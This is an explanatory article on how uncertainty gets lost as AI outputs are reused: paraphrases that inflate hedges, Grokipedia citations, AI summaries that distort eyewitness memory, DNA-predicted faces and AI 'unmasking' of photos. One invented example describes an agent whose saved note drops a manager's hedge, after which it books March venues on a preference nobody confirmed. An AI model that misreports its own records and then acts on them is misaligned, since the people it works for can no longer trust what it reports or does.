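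Models may also accept sweeping scientific claims too readily. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unqualified claims about research, and suggests that models may be less sceptical than people. This may be because developers train models to trust scientific sources in order to limit misinformation. The paper also allows that some of this trust is reasonable, since DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by pointing to related findings. Even so, such trust would be a problem when a summariser turns a 26-week trial into a general statement about a drug.

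### How generated text comes back through search

An AI-written page reaches another model by the same route as any other page. A program called a crawler downloads it, and a search engine adds it to an index. When somebody asks a chatbot a question, the chatbot sends a query to the search engine, which ranks the indexed pages or passages by how well they match it. The chatbot adds the text of the top few results to its input, writes an answer and lists the pages as citations.

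None of these steps requires checking whether the page is true or who wrote it. If the search system extracts a passage from the middle of a page, it leaves out any notice at the top saying that AI wrote the text. Generated text could also benefit twice from resembling the question, once when the search engine ranks it and again when the model chooses between passages. The 2024 experiment measured only the second effect.

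Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in 2025, is the best-known example of a large AI-written source. Techdirt describes it as a copy of Wikipedia to which Musk's language model, Grok, adds details and further articles. Its site map lists 5.9 million pages. The journalist Bill Adair looked up the articles about himself, and in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026) he also credits the AI with being good at finding facts in obscure corners of the internet. To a downstream model, a page with details found nowhere else can look like the best available source, even if some of those details are wrong.

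Chatbots cite Grokipedia, though far less often than Wikipedia. Everything-PR's *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that Ahrefs, a company that sells search data, counted 356,200 AI citations of Grokipedia and 24.9 million of Wikipedia, or about 70 times as many. The count doesn't show how many of the cited Grokipedia pages contained errors or how many errors reached an answer.

Citation counts like these also depend on the collection method. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds*, describes a test of OpenAI's API as a stand-in for ChatGPT. The two agreed more often on which sites to cite than on the exact pages. A total for a whole site, such as the one for Grokipedia, should therefore be more reliable than a claim about one article.

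A page can become wrong when the facts change and no one updates it. According to an investigation by the legal site Lawfare, quoted by Techdirt, Grokipedia stopped processing edits in April 2026. Lawfare's investigators suggested adding SpaceX's June 12 stock market launch to the article on the company and found that other users had already proposed the same edit, but all of the requests were still "in review". A chatbot that relied on that article would have described SpaceX as it was before the launch, and could have cited the article as support. In August, Antipov (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Маска тихо сломалась* that millions of people and AI services were still using the encyclopedia.

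Checking a Grokipedia article against Wikipedia may not help much, because an error that Grok copied from Wikipedia will appear in both. A reader who treats the agreement as confirmation is counting one source twice.

### How a saved note loses its "perhaps"

Many AI agents save notes to continue a task in a later session. Suppose a manager tells an assistant, "Dana might prefer to launch in March, but I haven't asked her yet." When the session ends, the assistant summarizes the conversation as "Dana prefers a March launch", which leaves out the manager's doubt. A week later it loads the note without the conversation and starts booking venues for March. When the notes become too long, the assistant merges them and shortens the entry to "Launch: March", which also leaves out that this was Dana's preference.

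The example is invented, but Belem and colleagues measured something close to its first step. They had models paraphrase a text repeatedly, each time starting from the previous version. The Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. With the scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first round.

If each round had an independent 20% chance of inflating each sentence that was still intact, about 67% of the sentences would be inflated after five rounds (1 − 0.8^5). The measured figure was 40%, which suggests that some sentences are much more vulnerable than others, or that later rewrites sometimes restore caution. An agent that rewrites its notes every day might therefore cause much of the inflation in the first few days.

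Saved notes could lose more hedges than these paraphrases did. The models in the experiment only had to reword a sentence, while a note also has to be short, and hedges are easy to cut. But an agent can be instructed to keep expressions of doubt, and the improvement from better prompts suggests that this would help. Linking each note to the original conversation would help more, since the assistant could then discover that nobody had asked Dana.

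### What happens to human reviewers

Organisations often count on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested people who had seen an event themselves and then read an AI summary of it. They first examined summaries from ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which each described two short animated clips, five times per clip. In both clips a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The main difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

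SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), an account of the study, reports that 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, and 60% of them added things that weren't there, such as extra pedestrians and vehicles. The results show that a model can write 300 fluent words about a crash without mentioning it, but two animated clips and a single prompt can't establish an error rate for video summaries in general.

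In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the clips, and 328 of them passed the attention checks. They came back 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary and answered 12 two-option questions, including one about which sign the car had approached. Among those who had read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the wrong one.

Sim and colleagues themselves put the wrong sign into the summaries, using AI-written text. The experiment therefore shows how a specific, plausible error affects a reader, but not how the models' own errors, which were largely omissions, would affect one. A witness may simply notice that a summary leaves out the collision.

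Guessing would have produced 50% correct answers, so at least some people in the misled group must have taken the wrong sign from the text. It is harder to say how much of the 38.8-percentage-point gap the misleading summary caused, because the accurate summary named the correct sign and probably helped some readers who had forgotten it. A two-option question also can't distinguish a person whose memory has changed from one who no longer remembers the sign and trusts the summary. In both cases, the witness repeats the upstream model's claim as something they saw, so to an investigator it looks like a second, independent observation.

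Misleading information can also distort people's memory of what they saw. SmarterArticles describes experiments from 1978 in which Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns showed people slides of a car accident and later gave some of them misleading information, such as that a stop sign had been a yield sign. The information harmed people's memory more when they received it shortly before the memory test than when they received it right after the slides. This is a concern for AI summaries because people often read them just before writing a report or making a decision.

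Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), what they were told made no difference to how many accepted the false detail. Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it also made no difference.

*First Impressions* (2026) found a similar gap between people's opinions of AI summaries and the summaries' effect on their decisions. Participants saw AI summaries alongside reviews by other users, and most said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the summaries had more influence than the reviews about twice as often as participants reported. Some people were swayed by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. Making such readers more sceptical may achieve little, because they are sceptical already and don't notice the influence.

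A conversation can have the same effect as a summary. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article, then assigned them to read a summary of it, discuss it with a chatbot or do neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots were honest and others were misleading. Chatbots that included false information increased false memories.

These results matter for police work, where officers in several American states already file reports that software drafted from body camera audio. An officer who checks such a draft from memory may adopt its mistakes. Writing down the main facts before opening the draft would give the officer an independent account to compare it with, and replaying the footage would be better.

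## What happens when police search for a face predicted from DNA?

Some detectives who have a stranger's DNA but no picture of the person pay a company to predict the face. Predicting physical traits from DNA is called *DNA phenotyping*. An ordinary DNA test compares two samples to see whether they could come from the same person, so it needs a suspect or a database entry. Phenotyping needs only the sample from the crime scene, and police often try it after finding no match in DNA databases.

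A laboratory first reads genetic markers, places in the DNA where people differ. A statistical model uses the markers to estimate the probability of each trait, and another program and an artist use the traits to draw one face. If police submit the drawing to face recognition software, the software returns a list of people whose photographs resemble it.

### What each step loses

Crime-scene samples are often tiny or decayed. A laboratory copies the DNA many times before reading it, and when it starts with only a few cells, the copying can miss one of the two versions a person has at a marker. The person then seems to have only the other version, and the model that predicts eye colour gets the wrong input. Sessa, Dervišević and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Physical Appearance from Low Template*, review the methods for such samples. They cite a study of 63 bones up to 80 years old, in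 which the laboratory recovered a full set of pigmentation markers from just over 55%. They rate predictions of eye and hair colour as robust and those of skin colour as moderately accurate, while face-shape prediction is still emerging.

Susan Walsh, a geneticist at Indiana University Indianapolis, built a free tool that predicts eye, hair and skin colour. According to The Intercept's *How to Build a Human*, other scientists have reviewed and validated it, and each prediction is about 80% accurate. Detectives can use a separate probability for each trait without treating any trait as certain. Ellen Greytak, director of bioinformatics at the phenotyping company Parabon NanoLabs, gives an example in Karp (2025), *DNA Phenotyping May Help Police, Or Spur Racial 'Dragnets'*. If the DNA gives a 98% chance of blue eyes and there are 100 suspects, police would leave the brown-eyed ones until later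 but not rule them out.

A drawing can't express that, because a drawn eye has to be some colour. If each of the three traits is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a drawing gets all three right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Some genes affect more than one of these traits, so the errors probably aren't independent, and the figure could be anywhere between 40% and 80%.

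Face shape is much harder to predict. It depends on many genetic variants with small effects, and on age, weight and injuries. Walsh told The Intercept that researchers "can't even do a nose right now" and that police shouldn't be able to buy predicted faces. She suspects that few police forces use her tool because it doesn't produce a picture.

Parabon, a company based in Virginia, sells pictures of faces predicted from DNA. Its Snapshot service grew out of a Pentagon project to identify bomb makers from DNA left on their devices, and the company began marketing it to police in 2015. Parabon told The Intercept that it bases its predictions on more than 1,000 volunteers, mostly young adults. It analyses their faces with principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to the few patterns that account for most of the variation. Parabon says this gives five main face shapes. The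 process loses any details that those few shapes can't express, however good the DNA sample is.

A forensic artist then finishes the image. DNA reveals neither age nor weight, so by default Snapshot draws a 25-year-old with a body mass index of 22, in the middle of the normal range. The finished face combines fairly reliable colours, a much less certain shape, an assumed age and weight, and an artist's shading, and viewers can't tell from the picture which parts are which.

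Mark Shriver, a geneticist at Penn State who worked on the Pentagon project, told The Intercept that the sample is far too small for predictions about individuals. A thousand volunteers from one population might begin to show how faces vary within it, but Parabon's volunteers came from many populations, so a model trained on them may mostly learn how populations differ. Greytak has described the predictions as estimates of whether a person of a given sex and ancestry has wider-set eyes than average, and she agreed that they can't identify an individual.

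According to Parabon NanoLabs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Snapshot*, each predicted trait comes with a measure of confidence and a list of the values that the company can exclude with 90% confidence. Face recognition software uses neither. It converts a *probe image*, the picture of the unknown person, into a list of numbers and ranks a gallery of photographs by how close their numbers are to the probe's. Averaging over the possible faces, as in the blood thinner calculation, would require many probe images weighted by their probabilities, but a search with one drawing uses only the best guess.

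Face recognition has to tell apart thousands of people with the same colouring, so it relies heavily on the shape of the face, the feature that is hardest to predict from DNA. Unless the system has a minimum score for a match, it will return the closest faces in the gallery even if the right person isn't there.

### The East Bay request

In November 1990 a stranger raped and killed Maria Weidhofer while she was jogging in Tilden Regional Park near Berkeley, California. The park district's police had the killer's DNA but found no match in the federal database. In 2017 they published images of the killer predicted from the DNA. The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley murder case from 1990 solved with genetic genealogy* (2025) reports that a detective had pushed for the images after coming across Parabon at a conference.

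In 2020 a detective from the same department asked to have a Parabon image run through face recognition software. The accompanying Snapshot report predicted a man with brown eyes and fair skin. The digital rights group EFF describes the request, citing police records released by Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked files. The details in EFF's article support only the request, though its opening implies that police ran the search. It is unclear whether anyone did, or whether a search produced any names.

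Investigators eventually found the killer by another method, genetic genealogy, which looks for an unknown person's relatives in DNA databases and narrows the search through their family trees. The department began working on this with the FBI in 2020, and in 2023 it led them to Jon Lipari, who had moved to Oregon in 1992. Lipari died by suicide in November 2024, before police had made contact. A laboratory then compared Lipari's DNA directly with DNA from the crime scene, and Contra Costa News (2025) reports that they matched. Neither account says the predicted face helped identify Lipari.

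A face search would have been a long shot even with a good prediction. Lipari was in his thirties at the time of the murder and in his sixties by 2020, while Snapshot draws a 25-year-old unless the police supply other information. Resemblance had already misled the investigation at least once. Detectives looked into a man with a history of stalking who lived in the park and resembled a composite picture of the killer, and they found that he wasn't the killer. (The composite may have been the 1990 sketch based on witnesses' descriptions rather than Parabon's image.)

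Parabon had warned its customers against such a search. Parabon NanoLabs' *Parabon Snapshot Forensic DNA Analysis Services Terms of Service* (2019) state that the composites are "NOT intended for use with facial recognition software". They also require customers to keep each composite together with its trait and ancestry predictions, and forbid them to pass on the face alone, even within their organisation. Keeping them together preserves information about uncertainty that is lost in a face recognition search, which separates the picture from the pages that qualify it. EFF considers the detective's request a breach of the terms and sees little means of enforcing them. Parabon can refuse further service only if it learns of a breach, and this one came to light through leaked files.

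### Publishing a predicted face

Police can also show the face to the public, who then do the matching. In October 2022, police in Edmonton, Canada, released a Snapshot image of a Black man in connection with a violent sexual assault in March 2019. The attacker had been bundled up against the cold, and the victim could give few details. There were no other witnesses and no camera footage. A detective quoted by Edmonton Police Service (2022) called the image "essentially a last resort" and said police would use DNA testing to follow up any leads.

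Global News reports that the police explained the image's default age and weight, and warned that the man might be older or have a beard or a different hairstyle. These warnings did little to narrow down who the image might show, and critics pointed out that it could implicate nearly every Black man in the city. Two days later the police removed it and apologised. According to CTV News' *EPS wants to keep using DNA phenotyping but add an oversight process*, the city's police commission then gave the force 30 days to design a system of community and expert oversight. The police chief said that releasing the generic image had been a mistake, but the force wanted to keep using phenotyping.

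Parabon kept the image on its own website for nearly two more years. It told The Intercept that it had heard of an arrest in the case and that its prediction had been accurate. A police spokesperson said there had been no arrest. Until police identify the attacker, nobody can check the prediction against a real face.

A published face can also mislead witnesses, much as the altered crash summaries did. Kara Moore, a psychologist at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that witnesses might find a composite more persuasive if they learn it came from DNA. Even an accurate face could make witnesses more confident than their original memory justifies.

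### Does Snapshot help solve cases?

Parabon's main defence is that Snapshot only generates leads. Police still have to compare a suspect's DNA with the crime-scene sample, which is the original evidence rather than the predicted face. If they always do this before making an arrest, a wrong face will probably waste time and lead police to intrude on people's lives, but it shouldn't send an innocent person to prison.

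Greytak told Karp that police had used Snapshot in more than 1,000 cases, about half of them involving phenotyping, and that phenotyping alone had helped solve about 15. That is about 3% of the cases that used phenotyping, although some of the others may still be unsolved. TDCAA, an association of Texas prosecutors, describes one case in which the company provided phenotyping without genealogy. Greytak acknowledges that police mainly want genealogy in most cases, and Shriver sees no evidence that the predicted appearances have helped at all.

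As evidence of its accuracy, Parabon cites 70 published composites from cases in which police later identified the person. Greytak calls them "damn good". The company has declined independent testing because its code is proprietary, and it considers peer review less important than serving its customers. It argues that real cases are the hardest test possible.

These comparisons can't show how well Snapshot predicts a face, because a composite with the right sex, ancestry and colouring will usually look somewhat like the right person, and like many other people. A better test would ask people who don't know the answer to pick the right photograph from others of the same sex, ancestry and colouring. Shriver told Karp that Parabon hasn't shown that its faces are better than chance or useful to human observers. The published cases are also a selected group, since Parabon posts only images that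 police have already made public.

The best-known success is disputed too. In 2016, Massachusetts police used Snapshot to investigate the 1992 murder of Lisa Ziegert. Greytak has said that the case file named thousands of people and that perhaps five closely matched the predictions. Police visited those men, and one, Gary Schara, fled when he heard they wanted to talk to him. His DNA matched, and he confessed. The Intercept found that Schara was already a prominent suspect, because his wife had named him to the police in 1993 and investigators had interviewed him several times. It concluded that Parabon can claim credit for little more than reminding the police of him.

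Greytak told Inverse that Schara was in the file but that the police had no strong reason to look at him before 100 or 200 others. Both accounts may be true. A prediction that moves a neglected suspect to the top of a list is useful even if he was already on it. A testimonial published by Parabon NanoLabs supports this more modest claim. In it, the district attorney, Anthony Gulluni, credits the analysis with supplying criteria for including and excluding people. But predicted colouring and ancestry may have been enough for that, so the case is weak evidence that the predicted face shape helped.

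Predictions can affect many innocent people even without a drawing. After the 2016 murder of Karina Vetrano in New York, police reportedly learned from DNA that the suspect was Black, and took samples from more than 360 Black men. One of them was Chanel Lewis, whom a jury convicted in 2019. His lawyers learned of the phenotyping only from an anonymous letter late in the trial, and Parabon won't confirm whether it was involved. In September 2025, Karp reported that a court had not yet ruled on a 2023 motion to overturn the conviction. Limiting Snapshot to leads makes it safer, but also makes its mistakes harder for the defence to discover, because prosecutors often don't have to disclose methods that police used only to find leads.

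### A published test of DNA-predicted faces

Parabon's method is secret, but the academic system Difface gives some idea of what such predictions can do. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe it in *De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images from DNA Sequence*, which used DNA and 3D face scans from 9,674 Han Chinese volunteers. One neural network turns 7,842 genetic markers into a short list of numbers, and another does the same for a face scan. Training makes the two lists more similar when they come from the same person and less similar when they don't. To generate a face, another model converts the DNA numbers into face numbers, and a decoder turns those into a 3D surface.

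Jiao and colleagues trained the system on 80% of the volunteers and tested it on the other 20%, or 1,935 people. For each DNA sample, they ranked the face scans by how well they matched. For about 64 people (3.33%), the right face ranked in the top 1% of the gallery, or roughly the best 19 scans. The text calls this the "rank-1 identification rate", which normally means how often the right face came first, but a note to the table of results defines it as the top 1%. Guessing would put the right face in the top 1% for about 19 people, so the DNA helped, but not much.

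Difface also had an AUC of 80.7%. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a correct pair of DNA and face gets a higher score than an incorrect pair, so guessing gives 50%. On average, then, 19.3% of the wrong faces would score higher than the right one. In a gallery of one million photographs, about 193,000 would rank ahead of the photograph of the person the police want.

In a gallery with equal numbers of men and women, a search that uses only the person's sex has an AUC of 75%, because it rules out half the gallery and ranks the rest at random. In a gallery of a million people, about 250,000 would rank ahead of the right one on average. Difface's published score is only modestly better than that of this simple search, which needs only an ordinary DNA test to determine sex. Difface might do better if it received the person's sex as an extra input.

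The rankings are hardly more promising for a police search. If the same rates held in a gallery of one million, a list of 10,000 names would include the right person about once in 30 searches. In 57% of searches, the right person wouldn't be among the first 200,000. A real search would probably do worse, because Difface matched DNA against 3D scans of neutral expressions, all made with one camera system, while police galleries contain ordinary photographs. The ranking test also compared the DNA numbers directly with the scans, skipping the drawing step, which could lose more information.

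Ten volunteers did much better at matching Difface's drawn faces to real ones, choosing correctly 76% of the time from 5 faces and 51% of the time from 20. The 51% is hard to reconcile with the ranking results, which imply that the right face should come first among 20 randomly chosen test faces at most about 23% of the time. Perhaps people notice something that the system's scores don't reflect, or perhaps the volunteers' line-ups were easier than random ones. The right face was also always present, which police can't assume.

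### What the average face would have scored

Jiao and colleagues also measured how far the predicted faces were from the real ones. The average error was 3.52 mm, which sounds small. Wagner, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on “De Novo Reconstruction of 3D Human Facial Images from DNA Sequence”*, object that the number means little without something to compare it with, such as the error from guessing the average face every time. They calculated several such baselines from scans of 4,047 people of European descent. Wagner, Claessens and colleagues (2025), in *Moving the Fine Print to the Front Page*, a companion article, give these figures for faces scaled to the same size:

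| Comparison | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Two people chosen at random | 3.66 mm |
| Difface's prediction from DNA and the real face | 3.52 mm |
| A simple prediction from details such as age, sex and body mass index | 2.33 mm |
| A person and the most similar other person in the data | 1.63 mm |

The average face also had a smaller error than Difface on these scaled scans. A program that ignored the DNA and drew the same face for everyone might therefore have scored as well or better. Wagner and colleagues urge caution, because the two groups of people differ and Jiao and colleagues did not state whether they scaled the faces. Without scaling, two random people differed by 5.01 mm, which makes Difface look better, but the average face's error was still close to 3.52 mm.

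Difface's results with incomplete DNA also suggest that its error score is a poor measure of whether a face is recognisable. When Jiao and colleagues removed more than 30% of the markers, the predicted faces lost their individual features and became more generic. Yet with only 10% of the markers left, the error had risen only from 3.52 to 3.96 mm, so a nearly generic face scored almost as well as an individual one. Jiao and colleagues present the test as a guide to how Difface would handle poor forensic samples. But Wagner and colleagues point out that many markers carry overlapping information, since earlier research on the same groups of volunteers had found only 166 independent regions of DNA. Removing markers at random may therefore leave most of the useful information in place.

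Jiao and colleagues included one baseline, a version of Difface that used age, sex and body mass index without DNA. They took its error of 7.03 mm as proof that the DNA was critical. But that error is larger than the error from choosing another person's face at random in Wagner and colleagues' data, so the baseline was probably faulty. Wagner and colleagues' simple model, which used the same kind of information, put 4.2% of people in the top 1% of the gallery, compared with 3.33% for Difface, but had a lower AUC of about 74%.

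The most serious objection is that the system may have been tested on people whose data helped build it. Wagner and colleagues traced the volunteers to an earlier genetic study and concluded that the researchers had probably used some or all of the test group when they chose the 7,842 markers. If so, the published results overstate the system's accuracy. Independent researchers could settle this with the original data, which Jiao and colleagues say are available on request.

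These findings apply to Difface, and Parabon's system could be better or worse. Difface had more volunteers from a single population than Parabon reports across all its populations, which should have been an advantage. Wagner and colleagues credit Jiao and colleagues for publishing their results, which allowed outsiders to find the problems.

### What the rules allow

Several European countries let police predict better-tested traits from DNA, but not faces. According to a survey of national laws by Wagner and colleagues, Dutch police may predict only eye, hair and skin colour. Germany also allows predictions of age, and Switzerland allows age and ancestry. The Swiss government can add face shape without another vote in parliament. In France, a 2014 court case opened the way to predicting "morphological characteristics", but it is unclear which ones.

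The United States has no federal law on the practice. In their December 2024 *Biometric Technology Report*, the U.S. Departments of Homeland Security and Justice recommended that police treat face recognition results only as leads and set minimum quality standards for the images they submit. The recommendations are not binding, and the Justice Department has since moved the report to its archive. A quality standard might not exclude DNA-predicted faces, because a computer rendering can be sharp, evenly lit and facing forward.

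Wagner and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a predicted face should show several plausible versions or blur the parts the model can't predict well. Either would make the uncertainty visible to a detective or a member of the public. Face recognition software would still need a rule for combining the versions, and might treat a blurred nose as poor image quality.

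## Can a face completed or sharpened by AI identify a person?

Predicting a face from DNA involves no photograph of the person. More often, people have a photograph in which the face is blurry or partly covered, and they use software to supply what is missing.

On January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. Within hours, X users asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" him, and Grok produced realistic pictures of him with a bare face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes several versions, including one of the man smiling.

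The pictures spread with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reports that at least two men with that name faced an outpouring of anger, though neither had any link to the shooting. One is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. Another, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and says he never goes by "Steve". Meta removed his personal Facebook account and rejected his appeal.

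Journalists could identify the agent, Jonathan Ross, without a picture of his face. According to Associated Press' *Minneapolis shooting prompts spread of misrepresented and fabricated images online* (2026), Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem said a vehicle had dragged the same agent the previous June. Court documents about that incident named Ross.

### Did the picture produce the name?

NPR and Associated Press both reported that it was unclear where the name came from. Hillis (2026), in *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals*, reports that the disinformation expert Renée DiResta told the newspaper publisher that people had probably put the generated face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong name. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) also suggests that people were running the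 fakes through face recognition, but mentions the publisher as another possible origin of the name. None of these reports includes a record of such a search.

Later accounts drop DiResta's "probably", much as models drop hedges when they paraphrase. CP24's *AI-enhanced images fuel confusion, false accusations after Minneapolis shootings* (2026) credits NPR with reporting that the picture contributed to the false identification, which goes further than NPR's article. Cooper and Farid (2026), who tested how well AI can unmask faces, write that the picture "led to" the false identification, citing NPR and the publisher's account.

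The name alone could have caused the publisher's trouble, since anyone who looked for a Steve Grove in Minnesota would find him. The picture probably mattered more for the gun shop owner, who Tuquero says resembles the generated face. If the name came from a face search, that resemblance is no extra evidence, because a face search picks out people who resemble the picture. It would still seem to confirm the name to someone who had seen both the man and the picture. Thompson (2026), in *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent*, found a Facebook post from the day of the shooting that combined the name with a generated picture and called for Grove's prosecution, so the name and a picture appeared together almost from the start.

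When Gizmodo asked Google's Gemini whether one of the pictures was AI-generated, Gemini answered that it was probably a real photograph. Gemini can detect an invisible watermark in pictures made with Google's tools, but this one was made with another company's AI tool.

A generated face can also make people doubt a correct identification. After the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, people used AI to sharpen the FBI's security camera pictures of the suspect. Some were confused when police arrested Tyler Robinson, whose mugshot looked nothing like the altered pictures.

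### How close does a completed face come?

Cooper and Farid tested three commercial tools, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They took photographs of 400 people, removed everything below the bridge of the nose and asked each tool to return the full face. Grok completed only 80 of the faces because it had no programming interface for editing images. They also had ChatGPT and Gemini remove real masks from photographs of 91 US senators and compared the results with the senators' official portraits.

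They scored the results with ArcFace, a widely used face recognition system that rates the similarity of two faces from −1 to 1. For reference, they scored pairs of photographs of 100 people, taken in different places and lighting, and pairs of different people of the same sex and race.

| Comparison | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| Two photographs of one person | 0.71 |
| Original and completed face, Gemini | 0.52 |
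| Original and completed face, Grok | 0.51 |
| Original and completed face, ChatGPT | 0.34 |
| Portrait and unmasked senator, ChatGPT | 0.41 |
| Portrait and unmasked senator, Gemini | 0.37 |
| Photographs of two different people | 0.04 |

The completed faces score far above a random photo, which would score about 0.04, so Gizmodo was too harsh in calling an unmasked face roughly as useful as a random photo from the internet. Much of the similarity presumably comes from the eyes and forehead, which the masks left visible. Cooper and Farid don't report how well the masked photographs would have matched without completion, so we can't tell from their results whether drawing the missing half helped or hurt.

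The scores for the 400 faces may be too high, because each completed face kept the pose and lighting of the photograph it was compared with. They may also be too low, because a real mask shows some of the shape beneath it, which a cropped photograph doesn't. The senators' photographs avoid both problems, but the models may have seen these famous faces in training.

The tools also draw a different face each time. ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, and the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. For Gemini, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.36.

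### What a search with a completed face would return

A face recognition system declares a match when the similarity between two faces exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the *false match rate*, the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. It also raises the miss rate, the share of comparisons in which the system fails to recognise the right person. Cooper and Farid measured the miss rate for the unmasked senators at five thresholds. The last column below shows how many false matches to expect when searching a gallery of 10 million faces at each false match rate.

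| False match rate | Right person missed | Innocent people returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17.3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40.7% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 10 |

At the strictest setting, a search would return about 10 innocent people. If the right person is in the gallery, the list has a 48% chance of including them. A name picked at random from the list would be right less than 5% of the time, and never if the person isn't in the gallery. AdaFace, a newer system, did slightly better, with miss rates rising from 6.3% to 44.5%.

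Searching a gallery of 10 million people with an ordinary photograph would also return about 10 innocent people, but the right person would almost always be on the list and would usually stand out. Judging by the published averages, the strictest threshold is a similarity of about 0.42, and the best-scoring stranger in the gallery would typically reach about 0.46. Another photograph of the right person averages 0.71. The senators' completed faces averaged 0.41 or less, so in a search with a completed face, the right person would usually rank below at least one stranger.

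These calculations assume that completed faces produce false matches at the usual rate. Cooper and Farid did not test this, because they set the thresholds with pairs of real photographs. If the tools tend to draw average-looking mouths and chins, a completed face could resemble more strangers than a real one does. The thresholds for the strictest rates are also extrapolated. Photographs of 400 people give at most 79,800 pairs, too few to measure a one-in-a-million rate directly, so they fitted a bell curve to the scores and read the threshold from its tail.

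Searching again with another version of the face makes things worse, because each new picture can add up to about 10 more innocent people to the results. A user who stops at the first plausible name can't tell whether it belongs to one of them. If several versions return the same person, that is weak confirmation, because they were all made from the same half of a face.

### When sharpening helps

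Software has an easier task when the photograph shows the whole face, even if poorly. Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, tested programs that turn a face towards the camera or sharpen it. They used 491,414 photographs of 10,575 people, mostly celebrities. For each photograph, they built a line-up containing another photograph of the same person and photographs of five lookalikes. The face-recognition model ArcFace ranked the right person first 89.5% of the time.

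Accuracy fell to 77.8% when Norman and Farid restored every picture in the line-ups by turning the face with one program and sharpening it with another. A program that builds a 3D model of the face, used alone, cut accuracy to 43.4%. The restored faces often looked better to a person but had lost details that ArcFace relied on.

Of the 30,535 line-ups that ArcFace had got wrong, it got 9,749 (32%) right after the turning and sharpening. But most of its answers were right to begin with, as is also the case when models revise one another's answers. Restoration that fixes 32% of the failures therefore lowers overall accuracy if it spoils more than about 4% of the successes.

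Norman and Farid therefore trained another program to predict which line-ups would fail, and they report an accuracy of 92.8% when only those are restored. That figure appears to assume perfect predictions, since fixing all 9,749 line-ups would produce almost exactly 92.8%. The program found only about half of the failures. It correctly flagged 3,178 line-ups, of which restoration fixed 221, and wrongly flagged 292, of which restoration turned 31 into failures, for a net gain of 190. If these line-ups come from the 48,965 set aside for testing, as they appear to, accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points rather than 3.3. Selective restoration may still be worthwhile, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported accuracy would suggest.

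Stronger evidence comes from dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models*. They shrank photographs of 500 celebrities until each face was 16 pixels wide, sharpened them, and searched a gallery of other photographs for the right person. They repeated the test with 90 people from a surveillance dataset. Their own method, FASR++, sharpens one picture using features from several other poor pictures of the same person. The table shows how often the right person ranked first.

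| Treatment | Celebrities | Surveillance dataset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 31.1% |
| GFPGAN, one picture | 19.8% | 17.8% |
| SR3, one picture | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| FASR++, several pictures | 59.6% | 52.2% |

SR3 had only the blurred picture, so it helped by making that picture easier to read. FASR++ did better still, and it used several video frames, which record more of a face than one frame does. GFPGAN improved the results for the celebrity pictures but made the surveillance results much worse, so a tool's success on one kind of picture doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

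Even the best method ranked the wrong person first in nearly half of the surveillance searches, although the gallery held only 90 people and always included the right one.

### Sketches, edited photographs and celebrity lookalikes

Police were using substitute faces in face recognition searches long before chatbots could draw them. In April 2017, a camera in a New York drugstore recorded someone apparently stealing beer. The face was partly hidden and the image so low-resolution that a face recognition search returned nothing useful. A detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so detectives searched with photos of Harrelson instead. They picked a candidate from the results, and officers eventually arrested that person.

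New York detectives also edited probe images. They replaced a suspect's open mouth with closed lips from a photo of a model found on Google, and replaced closed eyes with open ones. In other cases they mirrored half a face to make a whole one, or blended photographs of two people who looked alike. Recognition software treats the added parts like the rest of the face, so it can give a high score to a match based partly on another person's features.

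At least half a dozen US police departments allowed face recognition searches with sketches based on witnesses' descriptions. In a 2013 test of a commercial system, researchers searched a gallery of 10,000 photographs, and the right person appeared among the top 200 results for only 4% to 7% of the sketches. Choosing 200 photographs at random would have included the right person 2% of the time. New York detectives concluded that sketches don't work.

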